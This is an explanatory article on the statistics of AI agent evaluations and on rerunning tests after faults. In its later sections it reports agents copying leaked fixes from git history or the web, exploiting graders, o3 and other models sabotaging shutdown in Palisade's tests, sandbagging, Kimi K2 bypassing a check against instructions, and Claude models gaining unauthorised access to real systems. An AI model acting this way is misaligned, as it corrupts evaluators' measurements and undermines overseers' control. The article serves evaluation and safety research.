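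With σ at 1.5 points, finding a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent, since 2 × (2.8 × 1.5/2)² = 8.8. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, so a 1-point difference takes 36 runs per agent, or 18,000 attempts on 500 tasks. For a 1-point difference, the steadiest of their agents, with a σ of 0.7, would need 8 runs, and the least steady, with a σ of 1.8, would need 51. The same formula applies to a clean rerun, which compares the faulty and corrected versions instead of two agents.

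The formula assumes that σ is known. When σ is 0.7, one run per agent is enough by the formula to detect a 5-point difference, but σ can't be estimated from one run. The formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. A standard test found no significant departure from this shape in 11 of the 12 configurations, though with ten runs each it could have missed a moderate departure.

Other work finds that more runs are needed. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) studied methods that automatically improve the harness around a model, and calculated how many independent runs of each method would be needed to detect three sizes of difference with 80% power. The three sizes are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the improvements reported in nine papers on such methods.

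| Benchmark | 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 6.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 181 | 23 | 6 |

A "run" here includes both improving the harness and testing the result, so these numbers reflect variation in what the methods produce as well as in how a fixed agent performs.

With only one task, luck cannot average out across tasks. For the flight-delay task described earlier, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that telling the agents apart would take about 39 to 113 runs of each. When only three runs of each were compared, the weaker combination of agent and model came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

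### When the tasks set the limit

Most of the current advice goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). The paper treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, so a score's variance comes from both the choice of questions and the randomness in the model's answers. It recommends reporting standard errors (the standard deviation of an estimate), adjusting them for groups of related questions, sampling several answers per question, comparing models question by question, and calculating beforehand whether the test can detect the difference of interest.

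Making several attempts per question reduces the variance only up to a point. If an agent's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, Var(p_i) is 1/12 and E[p_i(1 − p_i)] is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per question, two attempts cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

For a comparison of two models, Miller gives the number of questions needed as:

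n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' values of E[p_i(1 − p_i)], K_A and K_B are the attempts per question, and δ is the difference to detect. ω² is the variance across questions of the gap between the models' chances of answering correctly. It is small when the same questions are hard for both models. In an example, Miller removes the attempt noise, sets ω² to 1/9 and gets 969 questions for a 3-point difference, and so advises that new tests should have at least 1,000. The 1/9 seems to be a mistake, because at the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes, ω² is 1/12, which gives about 727 questions.

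The size of ω² in practice has to be measured. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models across many tests, using millions of results on individual questions. For models of similar accuracy, attempts usually contributed more noise to the difference than the choice of questions did. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the standard error due to attempts was about twice the one due to questions. For two coding models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about six. Averaging each model's results over five consecutive training checkpoints raised the difference between them from 1.7 standard errors, which is inconclusive, to 3.5, which is strong evidence.

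Wang also found a useful rule of thumb. With one attempt per question, the difference between two models of similar accuracy p has a variance of about p(1 − p)/n. For two agents that each score about 50% on 500 tasks, p(1 − p) is 0.25. If each has an E[p_i(1 − p_i)] of 0.10, attempts account for 0.20 of that and ω² for the remaining 0.05. The margins on the difference between them are then:

| Runs per agent | For these 500 tasks | For tasks in general |
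|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.9 points | ±4.4 points |
| 10 | ±1.2 | ±2.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.0 |

With one run each, the choice of tasks barely matters, and more runs are well worth the money. After ten runs, further runs do little to improve a ranking, though each one still helps with a diagnosis. Even then, a lead of less than 2 points on these 500 tasks can't show that one agent is better at the kind of work they represent.

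Miller and Wang use the same formula but differ in emphasis because they use different values of ω². Wang disagrees more sharply with people who judge a difference only by how much scores vary between repeated runs. Those runs share the same questions, so the variation between them doesn't include the task variance. This objection applies to the 9-run and 36-run figures when somebody uses them to support a general ranking, but not to a diagnosis, where the variation between runs is the right thing to measure.

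Both warn against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2. At the lower temperature, however, most of the noise came from the choice of questions, which extra attempts can't reduce, rather than from variation between attempts, which they can.

### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting the task variance as a share of the total for a single attempt. This is the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC:

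ICC = Var(p_i) / (Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)])

For the agent that scores 50%, the ratio is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. Measurements with 64 attempts per question covered GAIA, a test of general assistants, and a sample of 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. The ratio ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on its easiest, and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES.

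The ICC determines how much extra attempts can reduce the variance in an estimate of general performance. Even unlimited attempts would remove only 23% of that variance at an ICC of 0.77, compared with 70% at 0.30.

The ICC is less useful as a measure of an agent's consistency, although Mustahsan and colleagues recommend it for that and classify values below 0.5 as poor reliability. GPT-4o solved only 6.6% of the hardest GAIA questions. Its chances of solving them were nearly all low, so they could not vary much from question to question, and that alone lowers the ICC. The published figures imply an average run-to-run variance, E[p_i(1 − p_i)], of about 0.04 for GPT-4o on those questions and 0.06 for GPT-5 on the middle-level ones. GPT-4o was more consistent by that measure, yet its ICC was 0.30 and GPT-5's was 0.75.

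Estimating the task variance from a few attempts also requires a correction. Some tasks look easier than others only because the agent was lucky on them, which makes difficulty appear to vary more than it does. Wang subtracts the part due to luck, and found that without this correction, estimates from five attempts per question were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions. The formula in the ICC study doesn't make this correction. Its estimate for GPT-4o on the hardest level fell from 0.43 with two attempts to 0.30 with 64, as would be expected of an uncorrected estimate.

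Another formula in the same study wrongly treats all attempts as independent when calculating the standard error, so 64 attempts at each of 86 questions count as 5,504 separate results. Miller warns against pooling answers this way. For GPT-5's 54% on the middle level of GAIA, the formula gives a margin of 1.3 points. The correct margin is 9.3 points for questions in general, which is the figure in the study's results table, and about 0.7 points for these 86 questions alone.

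When the total number of attempts is fixed, the study advises adding tasks before adding attempts per task. If the task variance is five times the attempt variance, 100 tasks with 4 attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 attempts each. This advice works well for measuring general performance. But if the goal is to diagnose a fault that affected 20 tasks, there are no more tasks to add, so all the attempts should go to those 20.

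### Tasks that come in groups

Many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one text or several bugs from one software project. An agent that does well on one task in a group tends to do well on the others, so ten related tasks give less information about general performance than ten unrelated ones. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which account for how results within each group vary together. With Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test, 1.88 times on MGSM, which repeats mathematics questions in several languages, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

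A standard planning rule is that drawing tasks in groups of m multiplies the variance of the score by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured ρ on two tests. It was 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, which produces many variants of each mathematics question from a template. The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from 10. On SWE-bench Verified, where the groups are the 12 software projects, the typical ρ was only 0.034, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

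Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. One common method repeatedly resamples whole groups to see how much the score varies. When Qiu applied it to 40 tasks from two projects, its 95% intervals contained the agent's score on the full benchmark only 53% of the time, and with one project they never did. Using a value of ρ from other agents' earlier results raised this to about 95%.

Wang leaves out clustering for simplicity, so the noise measurements described earlier may understate the task variance on tests with large groups of related tasks. Grouping doesn't cause this problem for a diagnosis, because chance variation is independent from one attempt to the next even when the tasks are related.

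### Small benchmarks

Most of the margins above multiply a standard error by 1.96. This relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred questions. If an agent solves 20 tasks out of 20, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, as though the agent could never fail. The Wilson interval, an alternative designed for pass-or-fail results, runs from 84% to 100%.

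In simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The clustered and paired versions also fell below 95% on small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a single score and Bayesian methods for more complicated cases. They deliberately give no minimum sample size for using the usual formula safely.

Miller recommends the central limit theorem for tests with many questions but doesn't say how many are enough. Wang considers about 100 enough for most purposes, with significant errors only for extreme results. The number of tasks can be a poor guide, however. In the earlier example, 14 verdicts changed in one direction and 6 in the other. There were 100 tasks, but only the 20 that changed carry information about the direction of the effect. The bell-curve approximation gives a p-value of 0.07, while the exact test gives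 0.12. The exact test takes no more effort, so there is no reason to use the approximation.

This dispute is about a fairly small error. An interval that contains the true value 92.5% of the time instead of 95% is about 10% too narrow. By comparison, ignoring the groups in DROP makes the interval three times too narrow, and pooling GPT-5's repeated attempts on GAIA makes it seven times too narrow.

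### Showing that a fault was harmless

Suppose an evaluator runs the faulty and corrected versions of a 500-task benchmark once each, and the corrected version scores 1 point lower. With a margin of 3.9 points, the difference is not significant, but the data are consistent with anything from a 4.9-point fall to a 2.9-point rise. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering and computing researchers, warns that a nonsignificant result may mean only that the study was too small. Collecting less data makes such a result more likely even when a fault does affect scores, so nonsignificance alone cannot show that the fault made no difference.

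To show that a fault was harmless, the evaluator has to decide before the rerun how large an effect would still count as harmless. This limit is the *equivalence margin*. If the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin, the data rule out a harmful effect. The guide uses a 95% interval. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tested how scaffolds change models' scores on safety benchmarks, uses the more common 90% interval. A 90% interval corresponds to two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a fall larger than the margin and the other a rise larger than the margin.

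With a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs and a margin of ±2 points, an evaluator needs about 9 runs of each version for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence, if the fault had no effect. A small real effect or a narrower margin raises the number of runs needed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculated how many test items are needed to show that a compressed model matches the original, and found that halving the margin quadruples that number. Among the benchmarks in that study, the number of items depended on how often individual verdicts changed between the two models, not on how hard the questions were.

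Rerunning only the affected tasks takes far fewer attempts. Suppose again that a leak could have affected only 20 of the 500 tasks. Those tasks make up 4% of the score, so a 2-point change in the total would require a 50-point change on them. With ten attempts per task in each version, the 90% interval for the difference on the 20 tasks extends at most about 8 points either way. If the measured difference is 3 points, the interval runs from −5 to 11 points on those tasks, or about −0.2 to 0.4 points of the total score, which is well within the margin. This takes 400 attempts, while 9 full runs of each version would take 9,000.

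An effect can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that the overall effect of ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, was significant (p = 0.017) but equivalent to zero within a margin of ±2 points. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and its margin was ±10.

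Those differences would not have passed at ±2, so the conclusion can depend on the margin chosen. *Safety Under Scaffolding* chose 2 points as the smallest difference likely to affect a decision about using a model. That margin would be too wide for judging a fault on a leaderboard where neighbouring agents are 1 point apart. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computations, avoids choosing a margin by reporting the narrowest one its data support. An evaluator who did this for the 20 exposed tasks would report that the leak changed the total score by less than half a point, and readers could decide whether that is harmless.

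## Reruns after answers leaked into the test

The earlier examples of leaked answers used invented numbers, but agents do find answers during real tests. Many coding benchmarks consist of bugs that somebody fixed years ago, and an agent with a command line and an internet connection can look for the existing fix. Only new attempts can show how the agent would have done without the answer. Evaluators often avoid that expense by marking the copied answers wrong, which can give a very different score.

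### Where agents find answers

Git, the program most software projects use to track changes, keeps every saved version of a project (a *commit*) in a folder named `.git`. The makers of a benchmark such as SWE-bench set the project's files back to the last commit before the fix, but `.git` may still contain later commits, including the fix. An agent that asks git for all commits, not just those leading up to the current version, can then read the fix and copy it. Deleting the branches that hold later work isn't always enough, because tags (labels that usually mark releases) can point to it too. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, an article by Poolside, a company that trains coding models, reports that such tags remained in SWE-bench Multilingual after its makers had cleaned up the other branches.

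Answers can also leak through other files. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents had found the solution to one of its hacking tasks in a configuration file.

The open web gives an agent the most ways to find the answer. The agent can download the accepted fix from GitHub, install a newer release of the library and read its code, or find a site that hosts the benchmark. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain describes an agent assigned a 2019 bug in jq, a small command-line program. The test machine had a version of jq from after the fix, so the agent couldn't reproduce the bug. It inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and began to search for the solution.

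A model may also have read the fix during training and reproduce it from memory. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that models that had seen the benchmark's problems in training were more likely to solve them. Sealing the environment doesn't remove what a model has memorized, so the score from a perfectly sealed rerun can still be too high. New tasks avoid this problem because they can't be in the model's training data, but, as CAISI points out, an agent can still look up an answer that is newer than the model.

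### CAISI's search through its own logs

In late 2025, CAISI published a review of logs from agent evaluations that it had run for other purposes. There were too many logs to read by hand, so CAISI used language models to search them for signs of cheating. It began with criteria that were too broad, flagging every internet search, for instance, and narrowed them as people checked the results. The models became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. CAISI also combined the verdicts of several models, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating it reported.

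| Benchmark | Tasks | How the agent passed | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Found the solution or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Read a newer version of the code | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench | 15 | Disrupted the server without using the specified vulnerability | Several, by at least five models |

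Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions in which the solver must find a secret piece of text. In CVE-Bench, the agent attacks a server through a known vulnerability, and the grader checks only for an effect such as a crash. GPT-4o passed one of these tasks by flooding the server with random data until it stopped responding. That case and o4-mini's five resulted from grader defects rather than leaked answers.

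The leaks that CAISI found had little effect on total scores. With one attempt per task, o3's two lookups could have raised its SWE-bench Verified score by at most 0.4 points. Claude Opus 4 also looked at later commits, but CAISI found no case where it read the fix for the bug it was working on. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer, and none succeeded.

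CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases and that the figures show what the tool detected, not how a model behaves in general. The number of attempts per task also differed between models on Cybench, so three cases for GPT-5 and one for o3 don't show that GPT-5 cheats three times as often. Detectors can miss cases, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6. After publication, a better detector found three more leaked answers, and the company lowered the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% (*System Card*, 2026).

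Planting answers is another way to look for cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) hides solutions and tests in the environment and records every time an agent opens one. This avoids false alarms, since each record corresponds to a real access. But it can't detect other kinds of cheating, so the resulting rate is a lower bound.

CAISI responded by taking its coding tests fully offline. In its cybersecurity tests, agents may still install packages and visit an approved list of sites. CAISI also rewrote its instructions, which had never told agents not to look up Cybench solutions. The CVE-Bench instructions hadn't clearly allowed agents to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. The new version allows this, and it warns that an attempt will fail if the agent disrupts the server without using the specified vulnerability.

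These changes should make future scores more meaningful, but a rerun with both the new instructions and the network block can't show how much each contributed. The block limits what an agent can reach, and the instructions may also change what it tries. Work cited in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that agents kept looking for answers after researchers disabled the network, but did so less when the prompt named the forbidden sources.

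### The SWE-bench history leak and IQuest-Coder

SWE-bench's developers had known that later commits could give away the answer and had written code to hide them. Members of the team explained on Hacker News that this code was insufficient. They called the leak an ordinary bug, said they had patched it, and thought it affected only recent models.

The patch didn't help evaluators, such as Cursor, who kept using environments they had downloaded earlier. Jain notes that SWE-bench had removed future history from its published environments and cleaned them further in early 2026, but that Cursor's copies were older. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes the same leak in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with longer tasks, and Poolside also found it in Multi-SWE-bench.

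IQuestLab, which develops the IQuest-Coder models, also used outdated environments. It first announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, then reran the test in the official environment and published 76.2%, according to aicybr's blog review *IQuest-Coder-V1*. In another discussion on Hacker News, a SWE-bench maintainer pointed out that the leak had already been fixed and advised evaluators to use the updated code and environments. IQuestLab's own page, *IQuest-Coder-V1 Model Family*, now gives 76.2% and links to a clarification.

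The difference of 5.2 points is 26 of the 500 tasks. If both scores came from single runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. The rerun is good evidence that something about the old environment raised the score, and the leak is the obvious candidate. To rule out other differences between the two environments, IQuestLab would have to restore only the later commits and see whether the score rose again.

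The difference doesn't measure how often the model copied the fix. The model may have copied it in far more than 26 tasks and been able to solve most of them without copying. The difference also doesn't show that the model reached the remaining 76.2% without help from memory.

The rerun also doesn't settle how IQuest-Coder ranks. In the table in the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026), the best competitor on SWE-bench Verified is Claude Opus 4.5, at 80.9%. A score of 81.4% would have put IQuest-Coder first, while 76.2% puts it level with Gemini 3 Pro and just behind GPT-5.1, at 76.3%. This comparison is fair only if the other models' scores came from equally well sealed environments.

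### Failing, dropping or rerunning copied answers

An evaluator who knows which attempts used copied answers can discard them, fail them, or close the leak and run those tasks again. CAISI suggests discarding the attempts when cheating is rare and having the grader fail them automatically when it is common.

Anthropic has used two of these treatments on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require an agent to search the web. After publishing Claude Opus 4.6's scores in February 2026, Anthropic ran an improved detector over the attempts. In the version where one agent directs several others, it flagged 11 answers that the agents had reached in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the sites with the leaks and reran the 11 questions, and the agents still got 8 of them right.

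The system card gives the first and last scores in this table, and the other two follow from its figures:

| Treatment of the 11 answers | Correct | Questions counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as correct | 1,099 | 1,266 | 86.81% |
| Count them as failures | 1,088 | 1,266 | 85.94% |
| Drop them | 1,088 | 1,255 | 86.69% |
| Rerun them with the leaks blocked | 1,096 | 1,266 | 86.57% |

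In the original run, the agents answered 85.94% of the questions correctly by permitted means. This is the right score if following the rules is part of the task, and it requires no new attempts. It is too low as an estimate of ability, because all 11 copied answers count as failures even though the agents could have found 8 of them unaided.

The 86.69% is the success rate on the questions where the agents didn't copy, so which questions count depends on the agents' behaviour. An agent that looks up the answers to the hardest questions is scored only on the easier ones, while an agent that copies nothing is scored on all of them. To compare agents, the evaluator has to drop the same questions for every agent.

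The 86.57% estimates how many questions the agents can answer when the known leaks are closed, which is usually what people want to know.

Anthropic did not rerun the questions the detector flagged for the single-agent version. It marked all 3 answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The other version also lost 3 correct answers, but those were the ones its agents failed to find again in a rerun. This inconsistency can't matter much here, since rerunning the 3 single-agent questions could have restored at most 0.24 points. Anthropic also rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so the scores of the other single-agent configurations may still include leaked answers.

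The choice of treatment matters far more when copying is common. At Cursor, a model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-Bench Pro. In 57% of them, the agent had found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it had taken the fix from the git history. Of the agent's successes, 63% relied on a retrieved fix. Counting those successes as failures would lower its original score from 87.1% to about 32%. When Cursor sealed the git history, restricted internet access and reran the whole benchmark, the agent scored 73.0%.

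The agent could evidently have solved many of the tasks whose answers it copied. In the original run, about 55 of 100 possible points came from copied fixes and 32 from the agent's own solutions, and it failed the tasks worth the remaining 13. Even if the agent repeated all its own solutions in the rerun and solved everything it had previously failed, it would earn only 45 points from those tasks. At least 28 of the rerun's 73 points must therefore have come from tasks where it had originally copied the fix, which is about half of those tasks.

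Cursor reran the whole benchmark, which is safer than rerunning only the flagged attempts. An agent may look for a leaked answer only after its own approach has failed, so rerunning only the copied answers gives it a second chance at problems it had failed and inflates the score. Rerunning passes that looked suspicious but were earned lowers the score, because the agent may fail the second time. On BrowseComp, second chances could have added at most 0.6 points, because the rerun restored only 8 correct answers out of 1,266 questions.

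### What closing the leak takes away

Cutting off web access keeps agents from looking up leaked answers, but it also blocks resources they may reasonably use. In CAISI's logs, the most common reason for going online was to install software packages. Agents in the cybersecurity tests also read documentation and used FactorDB, a database of factored numbers that helps with some code-breaking puzzles. A lower score in the rerun may therefore come partly from losing these resources.

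Cursor's results suggest that losing legitimate web access lowered scores only slightly on its coding tasks, at least for one model. In the same sealed environment, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point on both SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, while Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 and 9.1 points. If agents needed the web for ordinary work on these tasks, Opus 4.6's scores should have dropped more. But Opus 4.8 may make more legitimate use of the web than Opus 4.6, which could explain some of its larger loss. A third set of runs, with documentation available but the known fixes blocked, would help separate the effect of losing legitimate web access from the effect of losing leaked answers.

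The effect also differed between companies' models. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it went from about 3 points ahead of Opus 4.6 to more than 4 points behind in the sealed environment. Cursor has a commercial interest in these comparisons, but this result goes against that interest. Jain adds that the size of the drops depends on the prompt, since agents looked for answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

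Some fixes for a leak remove more than the leaked answers. Before each task, Cursor replaced the project's entire git history with a single commit, and it restored the original history for grading. This also hides the older commits, which developers often consult to learn why someone wrote a line a certain way. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group removes only the history after the original issue, so its agents can still read the earlier commits.

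Blocking only part of the web is riskier. Cursor blocked everything except package registries, the sites from which programs download libraries. But CAISI had seen o3 install the newest version of the library it was supposed to repair and read the corrected code. An agent can therefore get the fix from a registry unless the evaluator also restricts which versions it can install. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* avoids this by letting the agent connect only to the model. The evaluator then has to install every package a task may need in advance, or the agent may fail because one is missing.

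Evaluators don't have this option in tests of web research, because the agent needs the web to do the task. They can only block particular sites, and Epoch AI warns that the blocklist needs constant maintenance, since new pages may copy the questions and answers at any time. A rerun of BrowseComp is clean only of the leaks the evaluator has found so far.

Whether to leave a resource available depends on what the score is supposed to represent. CAISI's criterion is whether an agent would have the resource in the real situation that the test imitates. A programmer with a new bug can read documentation and old commits but can't download a fix that hasn't been written yet. By that standard, removing the fix makes a coding test more realistic. Taking the agent fully offline makes the test less realistic, and the score may then understate how well the agent would do at a job where it has the web.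 CAISI accepts that limitation for coding tests because agents can solve them without the internet, but it keeps some access in cybersecurity tests, where looking things up is more often part of the work.

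## Reruns in tests of safety-relevant behaviour

Some agent evaluations record whether an agent disables a safeguard, deceives somebody or enters a system without permission, rather than whether it solves a task. The fault in such a test is often in the information given to the agent. The instructions may conflict, or the prompt may describe the environment wrongly. The action may also be so rare that its absence from a rerun means little.

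A broken grader can fully explain a wrong score, but a misleading prompt may only partly explain an action, because another agent might have read the same prompt and stopped. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating such cases, distinguishes a *mistake*, in which an AI system causes harm without realising it, from *misalignment*, in which it knows that the action violates the user's intent and acts anyway. The post lists ten alarming behaviours for which researchers later found an innocent explanation, in several cases by changing the instructions and rerunning the test.

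### The dispute over shutdown tests

*Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, July 2025) describes tests run at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The researchers gave models a series of easy maths problems, and partway through, a message announced that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 attempts. When the researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

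Critics objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish the problems. Palisade replied with four new wordings. One told the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not completed the task, and the strongest added that this took priority over any other instruction. Sabotage became less common but remained frequent in OpenAI's models. Codex-mini, a coding model, prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests under the first of these wordings.

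A team at Google DeepMind then tested the same objection on Gemini 2.5 Pro and reported the results in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The team built a similar environment from Palisade's published transcripts. When the model requested its third problem, it was told that requesting another would shut the machine down. The team counted the model as compliant only if it then immediately requested another problem. Each row of the table gives the result of 1,000 attempts.

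| Instructions and timing | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that the shutdown takes precedence | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No mention of a shutdown, which comes only after the task | 100% |

With the clear statement, o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The test in the last row is particularly informative because it removes the conflict without rewording the original instructions. If Gemini had a strong aversion to being shut down, it should have resisted there too.

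The two teams' percentages are not comparable. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, while DeepMind counted any delay, including attempts to save work or submit answers early. That may be why Gemini always complied with Palisade's instruction but only 84% of the time with DeepMind's. DeepMind's clearest prompt stated the priority and also added an instruction to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing as a way of accepting the shutdown. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from that added instruction.

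Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well in DeepMind's environment than DeepMind's own wording. An evaluator who keeps rewording a prompt until a behaviour disappears may end up with one that works only on that model, much as choosing the best of several harness fixes inflates a score. DeepMind checked for this by trying its finished wording on the two OpenAI models. A commenter on Palisade's post rewrote the instructions as a grading scheme that gave points for accepting the shutdown. Sabotage fell to 0 of 100 attempts for o3 and o4-mini and 1 of 100 for codex-mini. The commenter advised caution about the o4-mini and codex-mini results because those models had been used to tune the prompt.

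DeepMind can conclude that conflicting instructions caused most of the resistance in this environment, so the resistance is poor evidence of a survival drive. It does not claim that its wording would work in other environments, and it does not rule out a mild preference for survival. Palisade can conclude that some models disobeyed an instruction most people would have understood. One reader of DeepMind's post compared the test to a maths quiz in which someone tells you to hand over your pen if asked, a situation in which few people would hide the pen.

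Another reader argued that "ambiguity" is the wrong description. In this reader's view, the model worked out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing and tried to prevent the shutdown, which is the reasoning that safety researchers fear, and a clear order merely outweighed that reasoning. A member of the DeepMind team answered that reasoning tied to an assigned task is much less worrying than a goal the model carries from one task to the next, because the person giving the task can add a rule that overrides it. Both readings fit the data. The behaviour disappeared under clearer instructions, which supports ambiguity as a cause but doesn't show that the original behaviour was harmless. People often give agents ambiguous instructions, and DeepMind itself treats the result as evidence of a risk of accidents.

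The teams also got different results when they added warnings about the model's survival. Palisade found that sabotage increased substantially in all the models it tested when the prompt warned that the model would "never run again". DeepMind's warning about wiping the model made no difference. But DeepMind added its warning to a prompt that already produced full compliance, so the test was unlikely to detect a weak preference for survival. Such a preference is easier to detect when the model complies only some of the time. Palisade's result is not conclusive either, because its researchers thought the models had probably recognised the warning as fiction.

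There is a similar dispute about *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. *Why did my model do that?* attributed sandbagging in two models entirely to ambiguous instructions. A critic objected that more detailed experiments on one of the models, o3, had found that instruction-following did not fully explain its sandbagging.

Sometimes the evidence counts against an innocent explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a coding task in which a check stopped Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, from saving its work until it fixed existing errors. In 13% of attempts, the model bypassed the check against instructions. When asked about the situation as an outsider, it never recommended leaving the errors alone, as it sometimes should have if it had misunderstood the task. It also bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix.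 The researchers concluded that it was avoiding work, though they found no sign that it tried to hide this. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, applies the same approach in six environments. Its researchers take possible explanations from the model's written reasoning, test them by changing the environment, and trust an explanation only when independent experiments support it.

### How much an absence can show

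DeepMind's 1,000 attempts without resistance are strong evidence, but many reruns use far fewer. If a behaviour has probability p in each attempt, the chance that it never appears in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 5%, an evaluator who repairs nothing and runs the test 30 times has a 0.95^30, or about 21%, chance of never seeing the behaviour.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate. The 95% limit is the rate at which a complete absence would have a probability of only 5%:

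(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Attempts without the behaviour | Upper limit on the rate | Chance of missing a 5% rate | Chance of missing a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

DeepMind's result is compatible with resistance in up to 3 of every 1,000 attempts, and the team says a larger sample might include some cases of it. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how much harm each case could do and how often people use the agent. At a rate of 0.3%, a million similar sessions would produce about 3,000 cases.

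These limits hold only if the grader notices every case. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit for 30 attempts rises from 9.5% to about 12%. The limits also apply only to the exact setup tested. A thousand attempts with one prompt are weak evidence of what would happen with a slightly different prompt, as the different results from Palisade's and DeepMind's wordings show.

To conclude that a repair reduced the behaviour, the evaluator also needs to know how common it was before. Suppose it appeared in 3 of 30 attempts with the fault and 0 of 30 without it. If the repair had no effect, all three cases would be in the same group about 24% of the time. With no cases after the repair, the behaviour would have to appear in at least 6 of the 30 attempts with the fault for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. When the only evidence is one incident in one run, 30 clean attempts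 can't show that the repair worked.

### Anthropic's wrongly connected cyber tests

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The tasks were hacking exercises in which the agent had to find a secret on a practice machine. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts stated there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the agent was allowed to attack.

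The July post described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. On 9 September, Anthropic revised that judgement in a longer analysis. It now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning as well, meaning that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also disclosed a fourth incident, which it had not yet studied in the same depth.

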